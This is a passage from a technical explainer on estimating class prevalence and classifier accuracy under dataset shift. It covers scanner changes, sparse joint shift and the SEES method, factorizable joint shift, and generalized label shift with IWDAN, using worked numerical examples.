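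The accuracy figures are not enough to tell how often such errors would occur in a real hospital. The simulations mostly changed the proportions of scanners already in the data, so they didn't test the classifier on images from a completely new device. Replacing the scanners entirely should be easier to detect, but it could distort the scores, and hence the prevalence estimate, much more.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists scanner, prevalence and population as differences between the same three retinal datasets. Roschewitz and colleagues could control the prevalence when they drew their samples, but changing the mix of datasets still changed the patients as well as the equipment. Radiologists grade breast density from the mammogram, so a different scanner could also affect the label.

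Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot distinguish a change of scanner from a change of population. They suggest combining it with records such as patients' age and sex. These records cannot reveal a prevalence shift by themselves, and they include only what the hospital collects. Another reviewer pointed out that Roschewitz and colleagues did not test whether using the procedure's result to choose a correction improves the classifier's performance.

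### Running old and new equipment side by side

Developers can try to predict the effect of a scanner before a hospital installs it. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares such predictions with real scanner changes in the same collection of US mammograms. Conventional stress tests predicted almost no loss of performance, but the AUC fell substantially on some scanners. Realigning the scores could not restore the AUC because it leaves their order unchanged. Counterfactual tests, which simulate how existing images would look under different conditions, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 96% of combinations of model and scanner but underestimated its size.

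Image headers usually record the scanner model and software version, so staff seldom need a statistical test to learn that the equipment has changed. A transition period with both scanners in use can help them measure how the change affects the scores. If patients are assigned to scanners by appointment time and not by health, both groups should have the same prevalence. Any difference in the share flagged that is too large to be chance must then come from the equipment. If the old error rates still hold for the old scanner, staff can use its scores to estimate the prevalence in both groups.

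This is almost enough to find the new false positive rate for a rare disease, as in the calculation for Kelly and colleagues' newer machines, but not for a common one. Suppose the old scanner shows a prevalence of 30% and the classifier flags 40% of patients on the new one. The false positive rate would be 14% if sensitivity were 100%, but 31% if sensitivity were 60%. The hospital would need confirmed diagnoses for some of the patients scanned on the new machine to decide between these possibilities.

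## COVID-19 results by age: when labels and a few features shift together

Hospitals usually know which scanner made an image, and they record details such as each patient's age and symptoms. If a disease becomes more common in one age group than in another, an estimator can use these records to relax the label-shift assumption. It can let age and the class priors change together, and assume only that the remaining inputs keep the same distribution within each combination of age and class.

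Chen and colleagues try this on COVID-19 test results that the Israeli government published for January 2022. Their classifier predicts whether a person will test positive, using features such as age group, gender and symptoms. To imitate a new variant that is more harmful to older people, they drew two datasets with equal numbers of young and aged people and set the positivity in each group:

| | Source | Deployment |
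|---|---|---|
| Aged people who test positive | 40% | 80% |
| Young people who test positive | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone | 40% | 65% |

Label shift fails because the share of aged people among the positives rises from 50% to 62%, and their share among the negatives falls from 50% to 29%. Covariate shift fails too, since an aged person's risk has doubled. The importance weights therefore have to depend on age as well as on the test result:

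| | True weight | Weight under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Aged, positive | 0.80/0.40 = 2.00 | 0.65/0.40 = 1.63 |
| Aged, negative | 0.20/0.60 = 0.33 | 0.35/0.60 = 0.58 |
| Young, positive | 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 | 1.63 |
| Young, negative | 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 | 0.58 |

Even with the correct overall positivity of 65%, correcting for label shift gives young and older people the same pair of weights, which is wrong for both groups. It is not obvious from the feature frequencies that age is responsible, because most of them changed between the two datasets but those of age and gender did not.

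### What stays fixed

Chen and colleagues call this kind of change sparse joint shift (SJS). Suppose the input has d features, and let I be a set of at most m of them. Write x_I for the features in the set and x_rest for all the others. The assumption is

q(x_rest | x_I, y) = p(x_rest | x_I, y)

In the example, x_I is age. Among aged people who test positive, symptoms must be as common as they were in the source data, and the same must be true of the other three combinations of age and test result. The shares of the four combinations may change freely. The weight of a case then depends only on the shifted features and the class:

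w(x, y) = q(x_I, y) / p(x_I, y)

If the set I is empty, the condition becomes q(x|y) = p(x|y), so label shift is SJS with no shifted feature. If I contains every feature, the condition allows any change, and unlabeled data is not enough to identify it. SJS also includes some covariate shifts. In the earlier smoking example, the share of smokers fell while the risk for smokers and non-smokers stayed the same. If the other inputs keep their distribution given smoking and disease, this is SJS with smoking as the only shifted feature.

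Chen and colleagues also give the example of a cancer model developed in rich countries and then used in a developing country, where more patients are young and cancer is more common among the elderly. They make the strong assumption that all other features stay the same given age and diagnosis. If patients there see a doctor later, their tumors will be more advanced than those of patients of the same age in the source data, and the scanners may also differ. SJS allows for such differences only if the records contain the cancer's stage and the scanner model, and if the source data include enough patients of each kind.

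### One formula for each age group

When staff know that age is the shifted feature, they can apply the two-class formula to each age group separately, as the town in the section on testing policy could do for people with and without symptoms. Chen and colleagues don't list their classifier's error rates by age, so the rates below are invented, but they closely reproduce the published accuracy results.

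| | Aged | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives flagged | 40% | 7% |
| Share of negatives flagged | 5% | 2% |
| Share of everyone flagged at deployment | 33% | 4.5% |
| Estimated positivity | (0.33 − 0.05)/0.35 = 80% | (0.045 − 0.02)/0.05 = 50% |

Averaging the two groups gives the correct 65%. If staff ignore age, they use a sensitivity of 23.5% and a false positive rate of 3.5%, the averages in the source data. The classifier flags 18.75% of all people at deployment, so the formula gives a positivity of 76%. This is too high because the classifier detects infections much better in older people, who now make up more of the infected. Its overall sensitivity has risen to 27%, and BBSE counts the resulting extra flags as extra infections.

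BBSE seems to have made the same mistake in the real experiment. Its weights had a mean squared error of 0.144, whereas weights of 1.63 and 0.58 would have had an error of 0.094. The difference corresponds to an estimated positivity of about 76%.

### When nobody knows which feature shifted

Finding the shifted feature from unlabeled data is harder. Suppose the records contain only two symptoms, cough and fever. In the source data, each occurs in 80% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people, independently of the other. At deployment, 50% of people have a cough, 62% have a fever and 36% have both.

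If only cough has shifted, fever still occurs in 80% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected, so the prevalence is (0.62 − 0.20)/0.60 = 70%. If only fever has shifted, cough still occurs at those rates, and the prevalence is (0.50 − 0.20)/0.60 = 50%. Both explanations fit the frequency of every combination of the two symptoms, so more unlabeled cases would not show which is correct.

A third symptom can show which symptom has shifted, provided that only one has. Suppose headache also occurred in 80% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected, independently of the other two. If it now occurs in 62% of people, it matches fever, so cough must have shifted; if it occurs in 50%, it matches cough, so fever must have shifted.

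Chen and colleagues' identifiability theorem generalizes this comparison. It compares the set of features that really shifted with any other set of at most m features. When the values of all features in either set are fixed, the distributions of the remaining features in the different classes must be linearly independent. With two classes, this means the remaining features must still help to distinguish infected from uninfected people. If this is true for every rival set and every combination of fixed values, only one joint distribution of inputs and labels satisfies SJS and matches the deployment inputs.

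With cough and fever alone, the two rival sets cover all the features, so none is left to distinguish the classes. The same can happen whenever m is at least half of d, because two sets of that size can cover every feature, so the shift has to be sparse. Even when the distributions are linearly independent, the estimates are imprecise if the remaining features together barely distinguish the classes. In the two-class formula above for young people, the denominator is only 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged moves the estimated positivity by 20 points.

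### The search for shifted features

Chen and colleagues' method is called SEES and has two versions. SEES-d is for discrete features, such as age group or the presence of a cough, and works as follows:

1. Choose m, the number of features that may shift, and list every set J of m features. With eight features and m = 1, there are eight candidate sets.
2. For a candidate set, introduce an unknown weight for each combination of its values and the class. For age there are four weights.
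3. Find the weights that make the source data look as much as possible like the deployment data. The comparison uses small groups κ of 2m features that include J, together with the classifier's prediction ŷ. For age, these are age and gender, age and cough, and so on.
4. Repeat this for every candidate set and keep the one with the smallest remaining misfit.
5. Use its weights to estimate how often the classifier is wrong at deployment.

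In step 3, the method minimizes

Σ [ q(x_κ, ŷ) − Σ w_J(x_J, y) p(x_κ, ŷ, y) ]²

where the inner sum runs over the classes y, and the outer sum over all the groups κ, their values and the predictions. Unlabeled deployment data supply q(x_κ, ŷ), and labeled source data supply p(x_κ, ŷ, y). For a fixed J this is an ordinary least-squares problem. With the invented error rates, flagged aged people who test positive make up 8% of the source data, and flagged aged people who test negative make up 1.5%. The true weights turn these into 2 × 0.08 + 0.33 × 0.015 = 16.5%, which is exactly the share of flagged aged people at deployment.

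The comparison includes the classifier's prediction because two or three features alone might not distinguish the classes well enough. The prediction condenses information from all the features, so including it makes linear independence more likely.

Step 5 takes the errors that the classifier made on the source data and gives each one its weight:

| Error | Share of source cases | Weight | Share after weighting |
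|---|---|---|---|
| Positive aged person not flagged | 12.0% | 2.00 | 24.0% |
| Negative aged person flagged | 1.5% | 0.33 | 0.5% |
| Positive young person not flagged | 18.6% | 1.25 | 23.3% |
| Negative young person flagged | 0.6% | 0.83 | 0.5% |
| All errors | 32.7% | | 48.3% |

The classifier's estimated accuracy therefore falls by 15.6 percentage points. The same weights also give the new class priors, because the weighted source cases in each class add up to that class's share at deployment.

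For SEES-d, Chen and colleagues prove that with enough data the search finds the right features with high probability, and that the error in the weights shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. They assume that SJS holds exactly with the right m, and that the predictions distinguish the classes at every combination of the fixed features.

SEES-c, the version for continuous features, builds the weights from simple functions chosen in advance, such as one linear function per feature. It minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared differences, and discourages weights that depend on many features. It is faster but doesn't have the same guarantee.

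### How well SEES estimates accuracy

In the COVID-19 simulation, SEES-d correctly identified age as the shifted feature. The comparison also includes KLIEP, a standard method that assumes covariate shift and estimates weights from the inputs alone.

| | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Correlation with the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 15.5 | |
| SEES-d | 16.7 | 0.996 |
| SEES-c | 18.4 | 0.996 |
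| BBSE | 26.3 | 0.857 |
| KLIEP | 1.58 | −0.112 |

The SEES-d result here is better than a user should expect from a single dataset. When Chen and colleagues repeated the simulation 200 times, the SEES-d estimates had a variance of 0.0033. They call this small, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for SEES-c and 1.7 for BBSE. A classifier that hardly distinguishes infected from uninfected young people could explain much of this variation.

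Chen and colleagues also simulated pure label shift, pure covariate shift and a joint shift on the same data. Converting their squared errors to percentage points gives these typical errors in the estimated change in accuracy:

| | Label shift | Covariate shift in age | Labels and age together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-c | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| SEES-d | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| BBSE | 2.0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
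| KLIEP | 6.7 | 2.8 | 13.9 |

BBSE and KLIEP are each accurate when their own assumption holds and poor otherwise. SEES was never far off, and this is its main practical advantage because staff rarely know which kind of shift they have. In other simulations it was slightly worse than BBSE under pure label shift, a reasonable trade-off for the extra flexibility. More data reduced the errors of SEES but hardly changed those of BBSE and KLIEP, as expected when a false assumption causes the error.

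These simulations satisfy SJS by construction. Real shifts may not, so Chen and colleagues also used US census data to predict whether people had a job, earned more than $50,000 or had health insurance. They trained a classifier on one place or year and estimated its accuracy on another. The table shows the root mean square error of these estimates in percentage points.

| Prediction | What differs | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
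|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | California, Iowa, Wisconsin, Puerto Rico | 2.90 | 3.00 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Income | California, Colorado, Kansas, Ohio | 1.90 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| Insurance | Iowa in 2014, 2016 and 2018 | 1.70 | 2.20 | 2.10 | 5.00 |

The paper's headline figure, an error reduction of up to 66%, comes from comparing SEES-c with KLIEP on the insurance data. Compared with BBSE on the same data, SEES-c reduced error by 19%, while SEES-d did slightly worse than BBSE. These results are for boosted decision trees. The paper also tested a neural network and a single decision tree, for nine combinations of model and dataset in total. SEES-c beat both older methods in all nine, and SEES-d did so in six. SEES-d, the version with the mathematical guarantee, was usually less accurate than SEES-c, perhaps because its freely chosen weights are more sensitive to chance.

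The census results are encouraging evidence that the method can estimate accuracy, but weaker evidence that it can estimate prevalence. If a classifier makes mistakes equally often in both classes, its accuracy is the same at every prevalence, so the accuracy estimate can be right even when the estimated priors are wrong. Low errors also don't show that the method found the right features, because nobody knows whether only a few features shifted between places such as Iowa and Puerto Rico.

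Users must also choose m themselves. In a simulation where three features shifted along with the labels, SEES-d's error changed little for values of m from two to five. The error grew when m was much too small or too large, but stayed below BBSE's. Chen and colleagues advise against SEES-d if more than half the features may have shifted.

### Tasche's analysis

Tasche (2023), in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, reworks this theory and finds several problems with the search.

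One of the new results is that SJS is nested, meaning that if it holds with age as the only shifted feature, it also holds with any larger set that includes age, such as age and gender. This follows from the formula for the weights, because a weight that depends only on age and class is also a function of age, gender and class. A clinic that suspects age has shifted but isn't sure about gender can therefore group its patients by both. If gender has not shifted, grouping by it makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them, as long as the remaining features still separate the classes in every group.

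Tasche also derives a correction for individual predictions. It works like the one for label shift, except that the multiplier for each class depends on the shifted features:

q(y | x) is proportional to p(y | x) × q(y | x_I) / p(y | x_I)

Suppose the classifier gives someone a 60% chance of testing positive. For an aged person, the multipliers are 2 and 0.33, and the corrected chance is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.13), or 90%. For a young person, the multipliers are 1.25 and 0.83, and the corrected chance is 69%. The single label-shift correction would give both people 81%.

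Tasche's identifiability theorem amounts to having a separate confusion matrix for each combination of shifted features and being able to invert every one of them. In the simplest case the method is then BBSE within each group, followed by adding up the results, as in the calculation by age. With two classes, the matrix built from the classifier's probabilities is invertible if these probabilities vary among people with the same shifted features. (As printed, the lemma requires variation only somewhere in the population, which is too weak. If the probabilities varied among aged people but were identical for all young people, the positivity of the young would remain undetermined.)

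The problems with the search are in steps 3 and 4. SEES-d scores age by how well it reproduces the frequencies of age and cough, age and fever, and so on, but it scores cough on a different list, such as cough and age or cough and fever. Using different lists does no harm if one candidate fits perfectly. But if SJS holds only approximately, no candidate fits perfectly, and one may have a smaller misfit only because its list was easier to reproduce. Tasche describes this as a risk of "comparing apples to pears", which could make the search miss the best solution.

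Even a fair comparison would not prove that the best-fitting set is the right one. Covariate shift can reproduce any deployment inputs exactly by giving each input the weight q(x)/p(x), whether or not the covariate-shift assumption is true.

Tasche suggests using the nesting result to shorten the search. Any set of shifted features that leaves out at least one feature is part of some set of d − 1 features, so it would be enough to examine the d sets of that size. This saves computation but no longer guarantees a unique answer, because any two different sets of d − 1 features together include all d, as cough and fever did. With many features, most groups would also contain hardly any patients.

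### Checking sparse joint shift without labels

Unlabeled data can refute SJS for a particular set of features. If age is the only feature that shifted, the scores within each age group must be a mixture of the source scores of positive and negative people in that group. A clinic can therefore run the mixture test separately on younger and older people.

As with label shift, passing the test is weak evidence that the assumption holds. The example with three symptoms shows how the test could miss a failure. Suppose fever and headache each occur in 62% of people and cough in 50%, and the frequencies of all symptom combinations match a prevalence of 70% with cough as the shifted feature. A doctor might find this plausible, since a new variant could cause less coughing.

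But suppose the prevalence is really 50%, and 40% of the uninfected people have influenza. If their influenza causes fever and headache as often as COVID-19 does, but no additional coughing, every combination of symptoms has the same frequency as before. Cough is then the only symptom that has not shifted, but SEES with m = 1 would select it as the shifted feature and estimate the prevalence at 70%. The fit would be perfect, and more data would not correct the error. The identifiability theorem does not rule out this error because it assumes that at most one feature has shifted, and here two have.

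Allowing two shifted features would include the true explanation, but three symptoms are too few to identify it. In general, a larger m makes the assumption more likely to be true and harder to refute. It also increases the number of candidate sets, so one of them is more likely to fit by chance. A test of the best-fitting set must account for this, for example by repeating the whole search in every round of a bootstrap.

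Tasche examines a related condition that is fully observable, namely that the inputs keep their distribution among people with the same shifted features:

q(x | x_I) = p(x | x_I)

In the COVID-19 simulation this condition fails, because more infections among older people also mean more symptoms among them. If the condition holds and the remaining features distinguish the classes, then SJS and covariate shift are either both true or both false. A clinic that trusts either assumption could then use covariate-shift methods, which are simpler. But both assumptions may be false. Tasche's counterexample does not change the inputs in each group but squares each person's probability of disease, so a 50% risk becomes 25%. The unlabeled data look the same as if no risk had changed.

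Deciding which features are reliable therefore depends heavily on domain knowledge. A doctor who knows that influenza is spreading would not treat fever and headache as reliable, whatever features the search selects. Chen and colleagues suggest combining SEES with a small number of deployment labels as a next step.

### Factorizable joint shift

Another proposal lets every feature shift but restricts how the shift depends on the class. *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) assumes that the importance weight is a product of two functions:

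w(x, y) = U(x) × V(y)

Factorizable joint shift reduces to label shift when U is always 1 and to covariate shift when V is always 1. In general, it is a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, an outbreak might raise the prevalence, and the hospital might then select patients for testing by features that the classifier also receives.

With two classes, factorizable joint shift means that the odds of illness change by the same factor, V(ill)/V(well), for every patient, because U(x) cancels when the weight for illness is divided by the weight for health. The COVID-19 simulation violates this. The odds of a positive test rose from 2:3 to 4:1 among older people, a factor of 6, and from 2:3 to 1:1 among young people, a factor of 1.5. SJS allows the factor to differ between age groups but, unlike factorizable joint shift, requires the distribution of symptoms to stay the same within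 each combination of age and test result.

Tasche showed in 2022 that this is not enough to identify the prevalence from unlabeled data. In the three-score example from the section on unlabeled data, 50% of deployment patients had low scores, 20% medium and 30% high. If half of the source cases were ill, the chance of illness was 12.5% with a low score, 50% with a medium one and 87.5% with a high one. We can now choose any factor for the odds, adjust these three chances and average them over the deployment patients:

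| Factor for the odds of illness | Chance of illness with a low, medium and high score | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (label shift) | 7%, 33%, 78% | 33% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 12.5%, 50%, 87.5% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 36%, 80%, 97% | 63% |

Every row reproduces the deployment scores exactly, because U(x) can be chosen to account for any remaining difference. With a suitable factor, any prevalence between 0 and 100% is possible. This holds whenever there are two classes and no score determines a patient's class with certainty, so a perfect fit is not evidence for factorizable joint shift.

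Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, examines what additional information would help. One option is to require V(y) to equal q(y)/p(y), the ratio of the class priors. This gives the common-factor assumption discussed earlier, in which the inputs of every class change by the same function of x, and EM estimates the priors under it. Tasche notes that each patient's corrected probabilities are then the same as under label shift with the same priors. So a doctor who accepts the common-factor assumption can still use those probabilities even if EM's mixture fits the inputs badly. The bad fit matters to someone who wants to know what ill people's inputs now look like, because only label shift assumes that these haven't changed.

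Even with that restriction, the answer may not be unique when the label is continuous. In one of Tasche's examples, the label can be any number and the only feature has two values, one of which occurs in 40% of deployment cases. Starting from three distributions, EM reproduced the 40% almost perfectly each time but produced three clearly different label distributions. Tasche sees no obvious reason to prefer one starting point, except that the source distribution is a natural choice.

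The other option is to get the class priors from a source other than the unlabeled data, such as a disease registry. With two classes, the priors and the deployment inputs determine a unique factorizable joint shift. In the three-score example, a known prevalence of 63% would imply that the odds of illness had quadrupled and that a patient with a medium score now had an 80% chance of being ill. A hospital can therefore use the assumption to help correct individual predictions, but it has to get the prevalence from another source.

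## Digits from two sources: requiring label shift only of a learned representation

Sparse joint shift and factorizable joint shift restrict how the inputs may change. Another approach is to transform the inputs and require the label-shift assumption to hold only for the transformed inputs. This approach suits images, where nearly every pixel can change while the object stays the same.

MNIST and USPS are public collections of handwritten digits, and researchers often train a classifier on one and apply it to the other. The images differ in resolution and in how much of the frame a digit fills, so the pixels of a 7 have a different distribution in each collection, and the label-shift assumption fails for pixels. But people write a 7 in much the same way in both collections, so a program that extracts each digit's outline might produce similar outlines from both.

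Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, turn this idea into an assumption. Let g be a transformation of the input, such as the inner layers of a neural network, and call its output z = g(x) the representation. Generalized label shift (GLS) holds if

q(z|y) = p(z|y) for every class y

If g leaves the input unchanged, this is ordinary label shift. Weak prior shift, which Vaz and colleagues assume, is the same condition with a given score as g. GLS methods aim to make the condition true by training g on labeled source data and unlabeled deployment data. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) places GLS in a wider family of methods that rely on a stable p(z|y).

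Some representation always satisfies GLS. A constant function that maps every image to 0 satisfies it, but is useless because no classifier can then tell the digits apart. If every image determines its digit with certainty, a perfect classifier also satisfies GLS, since its output for a 7 is "7" in both collections. We therefore learn very little from knowing that a suitable representation exists, and in practice we need to determine whether training has found a useful one.

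### Why matching whole datasets fails

Many methods try to give the source and deployment representations the same overall distribution, so that q(z) = p(z). A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) does this with an encoder that turns each image into a representation, a classifier that predicts the class from it, and a discriminator that predicts whether the image came from the source or the deployment data. Training improves the discriminator, but it also adjusts the encoder to make the classifier accurate on source images and the discriminator inaccurate. When the discriminator can only guess, the two distributions match.

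Suppose half of the source cases but only 10% of the deployment cases are positive, and the classifier makes no mistakes on the source data. It then predicts "positive" for half of the source cases. Its predictions depend only on the representation, which has the same distribution in both datasets, so it also predicts "positive" for half of the deployment cases. At most 10% of all deployment cases can be true positives, so at least 40% are false positives.

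A prevalence estimate also fails. The classifier makes no errors on the source data, so there is nothing for BBSE to correct, and it returns the share of positive predictions, which is 50%. A hospital that trained its classifier this way would conclude that the prevalence had not changed, whatever the true figure.

The same counting argument covers imperfect classifiers and imperfect matches. Write e_S and e_T for the error rates on source and deployment data, and TV for the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Then

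e_S + e_T ≥ TV(p(y), q(y)) − TV(p(z), q(z))

In the example the right-hand side is 0.4 − 0. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a related bound for any number of classes:

e_S + e_T ≥ ½ × [√D(p(y), q(y)) − √D(p(z), q(z))]²

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. The bound applies when the class priors differ at least as much as the representations do. In the example, it gives only 5% with natural logarithms or 7% with base-2 logarithms, much weaker than the direct count. Both bounds imply that when the priors differ, a closer match between the representations raises the minimum total error. Neither bound depends on the training algorithm or the amount of data.

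*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that when the priors differ, a representation generally cannot match the datasets both as a whole and class by class. If each class has the same distribution in both datasets but the classes have different weights, the two mixtures must differ unless the class distributions are linearly dependent, as they are in a constant representation. Outside such cases, DANN's objective, which is to match the datasets as a whole, rules out GLS.

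### What generalized label shift guarantees

If a representation satisfies GLS, any classifier that uses only this representation has the same confusion matrix in both datasets. BBSE then gives the right priors if the matrix is invertible.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also bound the change in the classifier's error rate, whether or not GLS holds:

|e_S − e_T| ≤ (worst class error) × Σ |p(y) − q(y)| + 2(k − 1)Δ

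The worst class error is the highest error rate for any class in the source data, and k is the number of classes. Δ is the largest change between source and deployment in how often cases of one class receive a particular wrong label. Under GLS, Δ is zero, and the two error rates sum to at most twice the worst class error.

Suppose the classifier from the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, is used again as the share of ill people falls from 50% to 10%. The worst class error is 0.10 and the priors differ by a total of 0.8, so under GLS the error rate can change by at most 8 percentage points. It actually falls from 7.5% to 5.5%. If sensitivity also dropped to 0.70, Δ would be 0.20 and the limit would rise to 48 points, yet the deployment error rate would be 7.5%, the same as in the source data. A prevalence estimate would still be too low. Because the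 limit can be so loose, the theorem is more useful for choosing what to train for than for predicting errors.

Developers can reduce the worst class error using source data alone, but they need deployment labels to measure Δ, which a good representation is supposed to keep small.

Even a representation that satisfies GLS leaves the class priors different, so Luo and Ren argue that developers must also reweight the source data. For a loss that never exceeds M, the average loss on the weighted source data differs from the average loss at deployment by at most

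2M × [TV(weighted source priors, q(y)) + average over classes of TV(p(z|y), q(z|y))]

Both terms are zero when class-by-class matching is perfect and the weights are correct. If the weights correspond to a prevalence of 30% when the true prevalence is 10%, the first term is 0.2, and improving the representation cannot reduce it.

### Learning the weights and the representation together

Under GLS, the mixture condition from the section on unlabeled data holds for the representations:

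q(z) = Σ w(y) p(z, y), with w(y) = q(y)/p(y)

Tachet des Combes and colleagues use this condition to repair DANN. Their importance-weighted version, IWDAN, matches the deployment data to a reweighted source instead of the original one:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every class.
2. Train the encoder, classifier and discriminator for one pass through the data. In the discriminator's objective, each source case counts according to the weight of its class. In the classifier's objective, every class counts equally, which helps to reduce the worst class error.
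3. During this pass, average the classifier's outputs to obtain the source confusion matrix C, with joint rates, and the deployment prediction rates m.
4. Find the weights w that minimize ½‖m − Cw‖², with no weight below zero and with Σ w(y) p(y) = 1.
5. Take the average of the old and new weights, and return to step 2.

Step 4 is BBSE written as a constrained least-squares problem. The constraints prevent impossible priors, which makes training more stable but also rules out negative estimates, which can be a useful warning sign. The extra computation is negligible because the problem is small even with 65 classes.

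The same change works for conditional domain adversarial networks (CDAN), which give the discriminator the classifier's predictions along with the representation, and for joint adaptation networks (JAN), which use a kernel distance instead of a discriminator. The weighted version of CDAN is called IWCDAN.

### Results on digits and objects

The experiments cover digits and three collections of object images. VisDA has 12 kinds of object, with computer renderings as the source and real images as the target. Office-31 and Office-Home contain 31 and 65 kinds of everyday object in several styles, such as product pictures and clip art. Because the original priors are fairly similar, Tachet des Combes and colleagues also created larger shifts by keeping only 30% of the source images from the first half of the classes (0 to 4 for digits).

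The table shows accuracy on deployment data in percent, averaged over five runs and, for digits, over both directions of transfer.

| | No adaptation | DANN | IWDAN | IWDAN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original priors | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Digits, larger shift | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA, original priors | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, larger shift | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
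| Office-Home, larger shift | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

When the two domains have similar label priors, weighting raises accuracy by less than two points on digits and VisDA. Under the larger shift, DANN loses much of its advantage over no adaptation, and nearly all of it on Office-Home. IWDAN recovers most of the loss on digits. CDAN is less sensitive to the priors, but weighting still raises its accuracy on the shifted digits from 88.2% to 93.2%.

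The researchers also made 100 transfer tasks from MNIST to USPS by keeping a random share of each digit, between 10% and 100%, in one of the two collections. IWDAN beat DANN on all 100, by an average of 6.6 points, and IWCDAN beat CDAN on 94. The gains grew with the difference in priors, as the lower bound would suggest. In separate tests with the true weights, nearly all of the gain came from the matching step. Weighting only the classifier's objective raised DANN's accuracy on the shifted digits from 83.2% to 84.5%, while weighting only the discriminator's raised it to 94.4%.

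DANN's mistakes follow the pattern of the 40% example. When the source was USPS with few images of 0 to 4, DANN classified 26% of MNIST's 3s as 5s, 18% of its 4s as 9s and 16% of its 1s as 8s. In each case, it mistook a digit that was too rare in the source for one that was not. IWDAN reduced the three rates to 9%, 2% and less than 1%, but it classified 11% of 7s as 9s, compared with 2% for DANN.

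The estimated weights matter most for prevalence. These come from the same runs:

| Digit | True weight | No adaptation | DANN | IWDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.24 | 1.49 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 4.21 | 1.95 | 2.31 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Without adaptation, the 4s appear almost twice as common as they are. IWDAN is much better overall and classifies 94% of all images correctly, but it underestimates the share of 7s by 21% and overestimates the share of 9s by 18%. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a close estimate for every class.

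All these accuracies come from the best moment in training, which the researchers identified using deployment labels. A user without those labels could not identify it, so every method looks better here than it would in practice. Choosing that moment probably doesn't exaggerate IWDAN's advantage, because DANN gets worse as training continues and so benefits from stopping early. A later comparison tests the same algorithms more broadly, on 560 pairs of datasets.

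### Weights that confirm themselves

IWDAN computes its confusion matrix from the source cases it trains on. Once the classifier makes no mistakes on these cases, the matrix no longer corrects anything, and the estimated prior of each class is just the share of deployment cases that the classifier assigns to it. That share depends on the weights already in use.

Suppose again that half of the source cases and 10% of the deployment cases are positive, but the current weights correspond to a prevalence of 30%. If training matches the two datasets perfectly under these weights, 30% of deployment cases will have representations like those of source positives. The classifier will label them positive, and the new estimate will be 30% again. At least 20% of deployment cases are then misclassified, even though every part of the training objective is satisfied. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove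 that any set of weights will reproduce itself in this way once the match is perfect and the source error is zero.

Whether training reaches the right weights therefore depends on how the estimates change before the match is perfect. If the true share of positives in deployment is 10%, the current weights imply 30%, and the classifier calls 25% of cases positive, the next estimate moves toward 10%. When the source error is zero, the estimate cannot get worse if each class's predicted share lies between its true share and the share implied by the current weights. In the digit experiments, this was true of most classes, though not of all of them early in training. IWDAN's weights improved throughout but did not reach the true values. Tachet des Combes and colleagues write that they don't fully understand these dynamics.

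*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) raises the related concern that the deployment data may not identify a model whose priors and representation are both unknown. It instead assumes label shift for most of its source datasets and allows the rest to be arbitrarily corrupted. For a hospital with a new scanner, a flexible encoder could make it even harder to tell a change in the images' appearance from a real rise in prevalence.

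### Classes that trade places

Even with the correct weights, a perfect match does not establish GLS. Suppose classes A and B are equally common in both the source and the deployment data. The encoder places source cases of class A on the left and those of class B on the right, but at deployment it swaps the two sides.

In both datasets, half of the representations are on each side, so the distributions match exactly. The true weights are both 1, and the algorithm estimates them correctly. Yet the classifier, which makes no mistakes on the source data, gets every prediction wrong at deployment.

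The estimated prevalence is correct here only because the classes are equally common. If 10% of deployment cases belonged to class A, the classifier would assign 90% of cases to it. The algorithm would estimate a prevalence of 90%, and the source data, reweighted to match, would again fit the deployment data perfectly. A disease registry showing a prevalence near 10% would expose this error, but when the classes are equally common, even knowing the exact prevalence would not help.

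A complete swap is unlikely for digits, because a classifier trained only on source images already recognizes about three quarters of the deployment images. Partial swaps are more plausible. The 7s that IWDAN placed among the 9s did not worsen the match much, because the estimated weights had moved in the same direction.

A match under the true weights is thus a necessary condition for GLS but not a sufficient one. Tachet des Combes and colleagues make it sufficient by adding a clustering condition. It must be possible to divide the space of representations into one region per class, so that every case of a class lies in its own region in both datasets. Within the region for class A, all source and deployment cases then belong to class A, and a match of the weighted distributions means

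q(A) q(z|A) = q(A) p(z|A)

Dividing by q(A) gives GLS for class A, and the same reasoning applies to the other classes. The swap violates the condition because class A occupies different regions in the two datasets.

Developers can check half of this condition, since they know where each source class lies. Checking the other half requires deployment labels, to show which deployment cases belong to class A. Two well-separated clusters in the deployment data are not enough, because the swapped classes form perfect clusters too. The condition is also very strong. If it holds, the regions give a perfect classifier, and developers could find the prevalence by counting the cases in each region.

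A more general theorem allows for some errors. With w_max for the largest class weight and q_min for the smallest deployment prior, it states that for every class

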